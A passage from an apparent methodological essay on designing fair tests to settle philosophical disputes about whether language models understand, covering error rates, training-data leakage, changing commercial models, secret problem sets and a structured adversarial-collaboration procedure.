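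The cut-off can also make a narrow result look decisive. A measured fall of exactly 10 points would be only about twice as probable if the deflationist were right as if the inflationist were. The two sides could agree to declare no winner if the fall is between 8 and 12 points. With 600 problems, each side would then have less than a 0.1 percent chance of losing when it is right. But the test would give no verdict about 8 percent of the time if the deflationist is right, and about 6 percent if the inflationist is.

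Adding problems to the test can't make up for leaving a possible excuse unchecked. With 600 problems and the simple cut-off, a verdict for the inflationist is about 100 times as probable if the inflationist is right as it is if the deflationist is right. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the reworded problems leaked into the training data, in which case even a model relying on shortcuts would solve 90 percent of them. That ratio then drops to about 9, and even an unlimited number of problems would raise it only to 10. Checking for leaks is therefore far more useful than writing another thousand problems.

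If people turned out to do 4 points worse on the reworded problems, subtracting this from the model's drop would add uncertainty, because the human figure is itself an estimate. With 600 human answers per condition at about 90 percent accuracy, it would raise the deflationist's risk of losing wrongly from 1 percent to about 3.5 percent, and more if each person answered many questions. It is better to use the pilot to remove problems that became harder for people, and then run the main test on the rest.

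### Objections

A company may change its model during the test. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which language models reached through shared online services gave unreliable measurements, even though the engineering was sound. The simplest remedy is to test a downloadable model, using a copy that nobody can change. For a commercial model, the referee can mix the two conditions, run them within a few days and repeat some problems at the beginning and end. If the repeated answers differ by more than an agreed amount, the run doesn't count.

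If the dispute is about language models in general, the two sides can make use of the changes between releases. Under the proposal by Thomas and colleagues, they would fix all the terms of the test now and run it on the next suitable model from each company. The inflationist would have to say which release must pass, and could no longer promise that a later one will. The deflationist would have to accept a pass by a model that nobody had seen when the two sides signed.

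Another objection is that published problems soon enter training data. The two sides can keep the problems secret, publish only a cryptographic hash of them, and send them to the model once, since every request to a company's model reveals them to the company. They publish the problems after the test and write new ones for the next round. This takes more work than reusing a standard test, but it would have removed Marcus's complaint about prompts that had been public since 2022. The model may still have practised similar problems, so a deflationist who thinks that practice matters has to list that objection beforehand and say how different a problem must be to count as new.

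The objection that some views predict no behavioural difference is correct. The protocol can't settle disputes about those views, because no score would count for or against them.

McQueen and Müller designed a procedure for disputes in which one person defends a theory and another criticizes it. The two participants first identify the weak points and agree on what would change their minds. The critic then states the strongest version of the theory, under the defender's supervision, before developing objections. The defender has to answer using what the theory's supporters have already published. The collaboration succeeds if the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument meets the objections, or if the defender concedes that the theory needs revising.

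Under such a commitment, an inflationist who disputes the octopus argument would first have to explain, to a deflationist's satisfaction, why meaning might require a link to speakers' intentions. The inflationist could then object that training on human ratings supplies such a link. Both could keep their views, but the deflationist would have to answer the objection from Bender and Koller's published account, or admit that the account needs an addition to exclude current chatbots.

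McQueen and Müller used the procedure on each other's theories. In one case, with a neutral mediator, they found that a proposal linking consciousness to quantum physics needed surprisingly many extra terms. They could find no philosophy journal article that had applied a similarly rigorous procedure to a purely theoretical dispute.
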